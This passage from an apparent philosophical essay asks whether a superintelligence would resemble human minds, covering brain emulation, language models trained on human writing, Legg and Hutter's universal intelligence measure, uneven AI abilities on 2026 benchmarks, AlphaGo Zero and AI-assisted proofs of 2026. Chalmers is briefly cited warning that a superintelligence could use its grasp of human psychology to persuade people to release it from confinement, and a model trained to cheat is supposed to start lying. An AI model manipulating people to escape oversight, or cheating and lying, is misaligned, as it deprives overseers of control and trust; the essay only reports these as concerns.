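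Emulations could help find that other method. Chalmers suggests running them on faster hardware or in large groups, altering them to make them more intelligent, or studying them to learn how brains work. An emulated engineer who thought a thousand times faster than the original would do a year's work in under nine hours. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, but Bostrom's definition is about performance. Speed would improve performance at many tasks, though it wouldn't give the engineer an idea she could never have reached at normal speed.

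To get such ideas, someone would probably have to change the emulation. That may be difficult, because the human brain could be at a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because a brain can vary in so many ways, and a designer could also switch to a very different design. His argument requires only a modest improvement, enough to produce a system more intelligent than any person, which could then take over the design work.

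But each alteration could also make the system less like us. Chalmers points out that even without deliberate changes, human-based AI (his term for emulated or enhanced brains) might drift from its original values. Emulations might come to care more about other emulations than about people, because their wish to survive would now apply to a different kind of body. The argument from emulation is therefore a good reason to expect a human-like beginning if emulation comes first, but how much of that likeness would last to superintelligence depends on how the later method changes the system.

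### Learning from human writing

The argument from human data does not depend on brain scanning, and it applies to systems that already exist. It starts from what a language model has to learn to predict text. In a story, a woman might find a letter that her husband thought he had burned. To predict what she says at dinner, it helps to keep track of what she knows, what he thinks she knows, and how angry she is. A model that has learned to predict millions of such scenes has in effect learned to produce a vast number of human characters.

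Developers then train the model to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant. On this view, their training mostly picks out and adjusts a character the model could already produce. The assistant's idea of honesty would then be a human idea, and any motives it had would come from people too. If developers made such a system far more capable without replacing the character, the result would be a superintelligence with something like a human personality.

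This view can be tested. Traits go together in people, so if the view is right, training a character to have one trait should tend to bring the others. For example, people who cheat are more likely to lie, so an assistant trained to cheat at one task might also start lying about unrelated matters. There would be less reason to expect this if motives came from the training scores alone.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a hypothetical language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different inner workings could produce the same pages. The writing of millions of people would narrow down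 the possibilities much more, but it would still consist only of outputs.

A system can also model human motives without having them, just as a confidence trickster can understand trusting people without being one. Chalmers points out that a superintelligence with access to our writing could easily model much of our psychology, and he warns that it could use this knowledge to persuade people to release it from confinement. The argument from human data is strongest if the system's only motives are those of the character, and weaker if something else in the network is merely playing that character.

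### How far imitation can go

Training a model to predict human text rewards it for reproducing our mistakes. If most students taking a geography exam write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect predictor of their answers will write it too. This suggests that a system that only imitates people will stop improving somewhere near human level.

The limit is less strict than it sounds. A model can combine skills that no one person has, such as tax law, organic chemistry and fluent Icelandic. Different people make different mistakes, so a model that gives the answer most of them would give may do better than nearly all of them. And predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Researchers writing a paper get their results by running the experiment, but a model predicting those results from the paper's description of the method must work out what would have happened.

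None of this makes an imitator much better than the best people at what they do best. Even a model that could predict an experiment's result would, if it only imitated people, write what a human author would have written. If asked for a proof that no mathematician could find, it would most likely produce the kind of flawed attempt a human would make.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to take the system past human ability, but this is different from the training that made it human-like. The assistant might keep its character while it acquires superhuman skills, as a kind person usually stays kind through medical school. Or training for higher scores might gradually favour methods and motives with no human source. We can't predict which will happen just from knowing that the system was trained on human data.

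### Learning about the same world

The argument from convergence would apply even to a machine that had never imitated humans. When a neural network processes a photograph or a sentence, its units take on a pattern of values, called a representation. A vision model's representation of a husky might be more similar to its representation of a wolf than to that of a teapot, and the same might be true in a language model trained only on text.

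Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that different networks measure such distances in increasingly similar ways, and that vision models and language models become more alike in this respect as they get larger. They hypothesise that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances.

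This might happen because the more a system has to be good at, the less freedom it has in how it represents things. Many ways of representing animals are good enough for telling dogs from cats, but far fewer also let you predict how an animal will move, what it eats and which others it can breed with. A superintelligence would have to be good at virtually everything, so it would have the least freedom. People have had to cope with the same world for a long time, so they may already have a rougher version of the representations it would use.

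That last step goes beyond Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about AI models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that if the hypothesis is right *and* brains share the same representation, then larger models, and models trained on more kinds of task, should match brain activity better. Even among AI models, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, regard it as an open question whether models converge on anything more than which items are close neighbours.

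*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, on which models may converge on the structure that generates their *observations*. People took the photographs and wrote the sentences that models learn from, so models might converge with each other, and with us, partly because they all learn from what people found worth recording. A machine that learned mainly from particle detectors and DNA sequences might divide the world into quite different categories and still describe it accurately.

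Two minds could share all their concepts and still have different motives. A butcher and a vegetarian, for example, can agree about everything that goes on inside a pig. Shared concepts would lead to shared motives only if anyone who understood the world well enough would want certain things. Immanuel Kant thought something like this, since he held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers observes that if Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion. He is more sympathetic to David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all. Even if Kant was right, a superintelligence would not have particularly *human* motives, because it would reliably want what reason requires, and few humans do.

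### The burden on a defender of human-based superintelligence

The usual answer to a requirement claim is that a superintelligence need not be like us. That answer doesn't work if the first superintelligence is an enhanced emulation, because an emulation is supposed to think as people do. If human thought depends on some feature F, the emulation's thought does too. The defender can then no longer rely on the example of Deep Blue and has to argue that a machine can have F.

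For an emulation, there is a general argument ready. The brain has F, so if F depends on the brain's parts and how they interact, a copy with enough detail will have it too. How convincing this is depends on the feature:

- **A special quantum process.** If Penrose is right, the copy must go down to the last of Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels. They warn that simulation may become infeasible there, and that quantum physics may limit what anyone can scan.
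- **A body.** Providing one adds to the work but raises no new difficulty of principle.
- **Consciousness.** Functionalists expect the copy to be conscious. Searle doesn't, but even if he is right, an enhanced copy could still outperform us. Pearce's view is more threatening, because if experience affects what people do and the copy lacks it, the copy should behave differently.

If an emulation lacks a feature that affects behaviour, researchers could find out by testing it. Sandberg and Bostrom treat emulation partly as a test of their own assumptions, with milestones that run from worms and insects through mice to people. If an emulated mouse couldn't learn a maze despite an accurate scan and a good simulated body, that would be evidence that the model had left out something important.

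Someone who expects superintelligence to come from language models can't use the argument from copying, since these models aren't copies of brains. She would have to show that a machine can acquire the feature from text, or that training can produce it in some other way. Dreyfus could reply that no text contains the skill of recognising your sister across a station. But unlike a defender of emulation, she can say that a human feature was unnecessary if a language model performs well without it, since the model doesn't have to reach its answers as people do.

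## The view that intelligence has no single scale to be surpassed on

Some writers agree that machine minds will be unlike ours and take this as a reason to doubt superintelligence. They argue that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities rather than a single quantity like height, so "more intelligent than any human" is not as clear as "taller than any human". On this view, a machine that works differently from us will probably be better at some things and worse at others, which makes all-round superiority unlikely.

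### Kelly's case against a ladder of minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly set out this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He says people wrongly imagine intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top, and AI about to climb past them. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, although it is dim in most other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects engineers to invent many kinds of minds that are "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

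That conclusion is too strong, because one mind can be plainly more capable than another even if no single scale ranks every mind. We may be unable to rank a squirrel against a parrot, for example, but we can safely rank both above a clam.

Kelly also argues that intelligence involves trade-offs. A mind that does everything would, he says, be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately but none very well. He expects artificial minds to follow the pattern of physical machines, which as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, though no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

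A superintelligence would only have to beat people, who are also general-purpose, and not the best specialised machine in every field. It could also use specialised tools, just as a language model that plays mediocre chess can run a chess program. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who might reasonably ask why anyone would expect one device to let people talk to friends, play music, read books, order food and do difficult calculations. Most people now carry a phone that does all of these.

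Kelly also suggests that human intelligence may already be close to the maximum. Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks this unlikely because the human brain had to fit through the birth canal, be carried around and run on very little energy, while a data centre doesn't have these limits. He adds that evolution didn't select the brain for algebraic number theory.

Kelly's remaining argument is that human-like thought at a useful speed would need something very like human brain tissue, because one computer can imitate any other only if it has enough time and memory. He concludes that it would be cheaper to have a baby. If he is right, brain emulation will be slow and expensive, and large minds made of silicon will be unlike ours, but that is no reason to think they will be less capable.

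### Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem

In the 2017 essay that Žalec relied on, François Chollet went further than Kelly and denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. A method that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

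Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future. In a world like that, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely to land tails next as heads. Our world has patterns, and some methods can find more of them than others. Yudkowsky compares three ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

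- **A fixed guess.** This method always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- **Laplace's rule.** After M heads and N tails, this method gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. It starts out knowing nothing about the coin, but after a couple of hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the fixed guess on the 73% coin, and it can learn any other bias too.
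- **A person.** She can also notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would never get beyond giving heads a chance of one in three.

Each of these methods is more general than the one before, though none is good at every possible problem. People are more general than octopuses in the same sense. Evolution prepared neither for the Moon, but people have walked on it, while an octopus could do nothing there.

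Yudkowsky's three predictors are a good answer to the theorem, but they are easy to rank because each can do nearly everything the previous one can. Squirrels and people are harder to rank, since each can do things the other can't. Future machines might be able to do nearly everything we can, as we can do nearly everything Laplace's rule can, or they might lack some of our abilities, as we lack some of a squirrel's. We can't work out which from the mathematics of prediction.

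### A scale designed without people in mind

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a scale that could measure any agent. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and wins money if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, but a clever player would also notice if they weren't fair.

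An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted total of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one.

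Some environments have to count more than others because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, for example, the right answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a polynomial that also fits those four numbers gives 58.

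On Legg and Hutter's scale, Deep Blue has very little intelligence because it gets a high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The score doesn't depend on consciousness, bodies or inner workings. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for our senses.

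Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute. But a perfect calculation would still leave the problem of the weights, which shows up even if there are only three environments. Suppose that their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, which makes the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and that a person and a machine earn these rewards:

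| | First environment | Second | Third | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

With the original weights, the machine's total is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.0125, or about 0.69, slightly higher than the person's. If we reverse the weights, the person's total is much higher than the machine's, although neither one's abilities have changed.

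The weights could change like this because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for the rules of chess, chess would be a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter admit that a different language can change how agents compare, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as you like. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score if it is designed for the language the measure uses, but it can score close to zero if the measure uses another. In one language, doing nothing gets almost the highest score possible. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They consider the languages in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a principled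 way to choose a natural one.

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

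Kelly therefore seems to be right that there is no neutral scale. But suppose a second machine earns 0.95 in all three environments. Its total is 0.83 with either set of weights, and it beats the person under any set because it does better in every environment. Similarly, a decathlon's points table can't change the winner if one athlete wins all ten events. Bostrom's definition, which refers to "virtually all domains", describes almost exactly this case, so superintelligence can exist even if intelligence has no single scale.

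This answer has a limit, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent beats another in every environment a computer could simulate. For any agent, they can describe an environment that gives full reward forever to anyone who makes the same choice as that agent at a certain point, and nothing to anyone who chooses differently. For example, an environment might reward only those who answer Turing's addition problem with 105,621, the wrong answer in his sample exchange, so a machine that added correctly would fail. All-round superiority therefore makes sense only over a limited set of environments. Bostrom limits his definition to domains "of interest", which presumably excludes environments that reward human mistakes, but people have to decide which domains those are.

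### Dennett on human yardsticks

The philosopher Daniel Dennett commented on Chalmers's article in *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012). By Chalmers's account, Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence we devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that an anthropocentric measure would at least capture something we care about, so machines going far beyond us on it would be enormously significant.

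Chalmers's reply seems right. If a machine surpassed every human doctor, engineer and lawyer, it would be little comfort that another species, such as dolphins, wouldn't have chosen those fields as the test. Dennett's worry is more serious for judging present machines than for defining superintelligence, because we may miss abilities we never thought to test, or overrate a machine that happens to be good at our exams.

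The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that telling Chalmers's levels of AI apart would require a way to measure intelligence. Chalmers had relied on an unspecified quantity, G, in his argument about self-amplifying abilities. The complaint is fair when applied to a forecast that intelligence will grow at a certain rate, but a claim that machines will surpass us in every domain needs only a way to compare performance within each one. That is often easier, since we can tell which of two chess players is stronger without knowing how much chess matters.

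Dennett had a more practical reason to expect machines to remain limited. In Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), a public conversation with Chalmers, he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build but would be foolish and cost too much. He wanted "smart tools", not artificial colleagues. Chalmers doubted that people would stop at tools. For example, a navigation program first shows you the route, and then somebody adds a button that lets the car follow it. So far, the existence of organisations that hope to build AGI supports Chalmers's view.

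### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the fullest recent statement of the case against a single scale of intelligence. Someone could list every kind of intellectual task, weight each one, and combine a system's results into an overall score of, say, 3.56. Someone else could make an equally reasonable list and get a very different number. They doubt that even human intelligence is one thing. Making out the objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving word puzzles.

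They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, that occasionally makes errors hardly any person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think a few such errors prove a system stupid, since optical illusions fool nearly all of us, and a being immune to them might find our mistakes just as ridiculous.

They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system", which surpasses us in at least one skill but falls below an ordinary adult in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems. They already do some things so well that their makers would have to dumb them down to match a normal person on every task. She therefore rejects the common assumption that AI must become like us before it surpasses us, and she warns that anyone waiting for AI to become like us may be caught off guard.

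The toy case supports her warning. The first machine, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, is a savant system. If its makers raised the last reward to 0.95, it would beat the person on all three without ever having had a human pattern of ability. The date a savant system becomes a superintelligence depends on its weakest abilities, not its average, so the change could be sudden.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a change is unlikely. They predict we will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. But a difference in architecture only gives us a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and an AI with uneven abilities could still surpass us in all of them. To show that people will stay ahead at something, one would need to identify an ability for which the brain's way of working is hard to beat. Knowing what people will find funny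 might be one, because a comedian can try a joke on herself first.

### The evidence on uneven ability

Present AI systems have a strange pattern of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that would challenge professional researchers. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty, but many people can use a computer, and very few could solve even one of the mathematics problems.

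*On the measure of intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced ARC, the best-known test of what people find easy and machines find hard. Its puzzles are meant to measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so the test uses a human standard by design. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released an interactive version called ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

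According to ARC Prize, by November 2026 OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can evidently make a large difference. According to MindStudio, a software company, OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra with an adapted set-up that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at puzzles, so some of a model's apparent lack of intelligence may be a lack of memory.

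For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

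Most people couldn't meet Epoch's standard either, so its study doesn't show that the models are worse than an ordinary person. But a superintelligence has to surpass the best people, and these models fell short of people who are good at the tasks. The tasks also came from one organisation, so they are a small sample of the work that people do.

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*. Looking for the same pattern among AI models might be a way to measure how uneven AI is. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his debate with Aaronson, accepts *g* as a measure of differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine will often have a better sound system too, but that correlation does not explain how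 engines work. He adds that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, we would have had it since the 1970s, when programs could already beat people on many of the questions.

A common factor among AI models would be useful for comparing them with each other, but Epoch's results suggest that it would leave something out. The two models that were 17 points apart on real work are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Even a perfect common factor wouldn't show how models compare with people, just as a rating that worked for every car wouldn't show whether a car is better than a horse, which can cross ditches that a car can't.

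### How well the prediction has held up

Chilson and Schwitzgebel published their prediction in February 2026, a month before the release of ARC-AGI-3. People found the test easy, while the best models, which were built very differently from brains, could hardly do it at all. This seemed at first to be the kind of human advantage Chilson and Schwitzgebel had in mind. Developers then closed most of the gap in eight months without copying a brain, so the difference in architecture was not enough to preserve that advantage.

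Epoch's study gives the prediction more support, since it found skilled people still ahead on every task. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel never said which advantages people would keep, so the prediction is hard to refute. Whenever machines catch up at one thing, somebody can point to another. It would be fairer to ask whether the remaining advantages are shrinking, and whether it is getting harder to design a test that people pass and machines fail. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that these advantages can shrink very fast when developers have a clear score to improve. People may stay ahead for longer at judging which of several findings matters most, because that is harder to score.

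Some advantages could also last because nobody tries to remove them. After more than a century of aviation, airliners still can't perch on a branch as a bird can, and airlines have no use for one that could.

### Whether a few gaps would matter

Bostrom's definition allows a few gaps, and how much each one matters depends on what else it affects. Being worse than humans at wine tasting would affect little else, but a machine that couldn't recognise its own bad work would be weaker at almost every long project. Epoch found something like this second gap in current models.

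People could do the parts that the machine does badly, but this would take time. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, each of which takes a person a day. If a machine does 95 of them in a minute each and people do the other five, the project takes a little over five days instead of a hundred. Making the machine a thousand times faster would hardly help, because people would still need five days for their steps.

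Most businesses would welcome a twentyfold improvement, whether or not the machine counted as a superintelligence. Gaps in the machine's abilities matter more for an intelligence explosion. If designing each new generation of AI includes a few steps that only people can do well, every generation has to wait for people to do them, and progress could be very fast without becoming explosive. But the gaps hardly matter for some dangers. A system that was far better than any person at breaking into computer networks could do great harm even if it lacked unrelated abilities, such as a sense of humour.

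## Whether machines surpass people by methods that are not human

The views above disagree about whether a machine must think as people do to reach the highest level of performance. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without his intuition, but its programmers had built human chess knowledge into it. A machine that learns without any human knowledge is a better test, and researchers have built one for the board game Go.

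### Go without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Its training had begun with predicting the moves of human experts. DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its training repeats four steps:

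1. A neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these figures to explore 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way and records the winners.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the results. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

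After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version that had defeated Lee.

To find out what human games contribute, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It chose the expert's move 60.4% of the time on its test set, and it predicted both human moves and the winners of professional games better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught network was beating it at Go within 24 hours of starting to train. This result fits the expectation that a system that only imitates people will stop improving somewhere near human level.

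A program that starts with human games can still surpass people if it goes on to learn in another way. AlphaGo Master began with human games, improved by playing itself, and beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the match doesn't show how much difference the human games made. Both programs far surpassed people through reinforcement learning.

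AlphaGo Zero was also partly human-like. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, along with much of their knowledge of openings, tactics and territory, before it began to play previously unknown variations more often. This gives some support to the argument from convergence, since a machine that had never imitated anyone still arrived at many human ideas by playing the same game. However, it learned them in a different order. A ladder, a chase that can run right across the board, is one of the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in its training.

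### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by the same kind of self-play. Such a program might beat people by calculating more, by using what people already know in different ways, or by using knowledge people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the last two advantages and tried to teach people what they found.

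The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that went with particular plans, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI program could learn it and use it to do better at a task. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

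All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples of its play than before. Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but their comments suggested they understood the plans. In one position, most players would take a pawn or piece with the rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero never acquired these habits.

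They conclude that AlphaZero has some knowledge that people lack but can learn. That is true of the concepts they tested, but they had discarded any that their second program couldn't learn. AlphaZero may have other knowledge that nobody could teach to a grandmaster, and this method would not have found it.

### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

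OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff gave the problem to groups of AI agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's speed can never become infinite, and others that it can. Nearly a hundred agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful findings between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, and its proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

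These agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving the problem, roughly the length of a million novels. No human team could work at that scale. But the agents worked in groups, exchanged messages and pooled partial results, as human researchers do.

How much of the credit belongs to people is disputed. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released proofs of closely related results, which he had found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and a lot of help from AI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing of this work. The pair had also been entering their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer.

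OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. Its announcement said that anonymised data from the pair's sessions was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the company has also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to find a solution. At a briefing covered by Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that its model had solved the frictionless problem by totally different means. Its method for Navier–Stokes, however, was similar to the pair's.

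Even if OpenAI is right about all of this, the main strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that both efforts relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair had built flows from infinitely many layers, each of which behaves well on its own. In a post on the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the broad movements in such a flow amplify tiny ripples, which take over just before the blowup so that the next round can begin. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work only with an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the AI-assisted proofs overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

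Later proofs also draw on known ideas. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the proof as following "one of the expected paths", which is to build an approximate solution by computer and then show rigorously that an exact one lies nearby. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions closely connected with prime numbers. That proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. On a very early reading, Tao thought it appeared to use the full power of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two modern fields that people had developed.

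A proof from December is harder to classify as human-like or not. It concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, moves most points but maps its own axis onto itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every such operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space most like ours, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. On December 2, Anthropic posted a proof by an internal version of its model Claude that the answer is no. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the proof's five pages with a century of research. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the Lean version passes three separate proof checkers. Mathematicians already had counterexamples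 in a wider class of spaces, so looking for one in a Hilbert space was a familiar idea. They have had only a few days to work out how much of the construction is new.

### How much the proofs and games show

The objection from human understanding now fails for mathematics, because machines that prove such theorems either have that understanding or can prove them without it.

The proofs are weaker evidence that machines can surpass us without learning from people. OpenAI's agents could read what mathematicians had written, and their successful strategy originated in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. The mathematical equivalent of AlphaGo Zero would start from a few axioms and invent everything else itself.

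AlphaGo Zero did take such a route, but Go is unusually well suited to it. The rules are complete, so the program could simulate every game perfectly. Every game also ends with a clear winner, and the larger version played 29 million of them. In medicine, nobody can be sure that real patients would respond in the same way as simulated ones.

Mathematics is much more open-ended than Go, since a proof may use ideas that nobody has thought of. But checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a system can try a huge number of approaches and discard those that fail. Performance in such a field may be weak evidence of ability in fields where mistakes are hard to detect.

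Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. Winning is the whole aim of a chess game, but mathematicians also want to learn something from a proof. NPR found mathematicians struggling with OpenAI's 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano said it was "not written for humans" and didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

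By that standard, the system did worse than a good mathematician would have. This weakness may be temporary, because Alpöge, Buckmaster and a colleague have since relied heavily on AI to produce a readable proof about frictionless fluids. But explaining something well requires anticipating what will puzzle a reader, and people may have a lasting advantage at that.

### Tasks that might still need a human mind

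A human mind is most likely to be needed where success depends on how people think or feel, or where it takes years to learn whether a judgment was good. The most plausible cases are reading people, choosing research questions and making ethical judgments.

A woman who wants to know how her brother will take bad news can imagine hearing it herself. Her brain works much like his, so her own reaction is a reasonable first guess. A machine with a very different mind would have to learn about people from the outside, as meteorologists learn about storms. That may be enough, since meteorologists forecast storms fairly well.

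To test whether reading people requires a human mind, researchers could show recorded interviews with strangers to a machine and to people who judge character well, such as experienced negotiators. Both would predict what each stranger will do over the next year, such as leave a job, forgive a relative or start drinking again. If the machine predicted better than the best human judges, even in situations unlike any in its training, then reading people would not require a human mind. If machines that were superhuman at science still predicted worse than the judges after years of training on such outcomes, that would be strong evidence of a human advantage. A language model that beat the judges might still be predicting by something like imagining a human character, and researchers would have to examine its inner workings to tell.

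Choosing research questions is different because a question is often valuable for what people learn while answering it. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, since engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He worried that an AI proof might prevent the problem from leading to further advances. People also made most of the choices about what to work on, as the Clay Institute selected the problem and OpenAI's staff decided when to concentrate on it.

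Machines can partly make up for poor judgment by trying many approaches at once, as OpenAI's agents did. This works when an attempt takes a few hours of computing, but not when it takes five years in a laboratory. Epoch found that recent models have trouble picking out the most important results, which suggests that their judgment is still weak.

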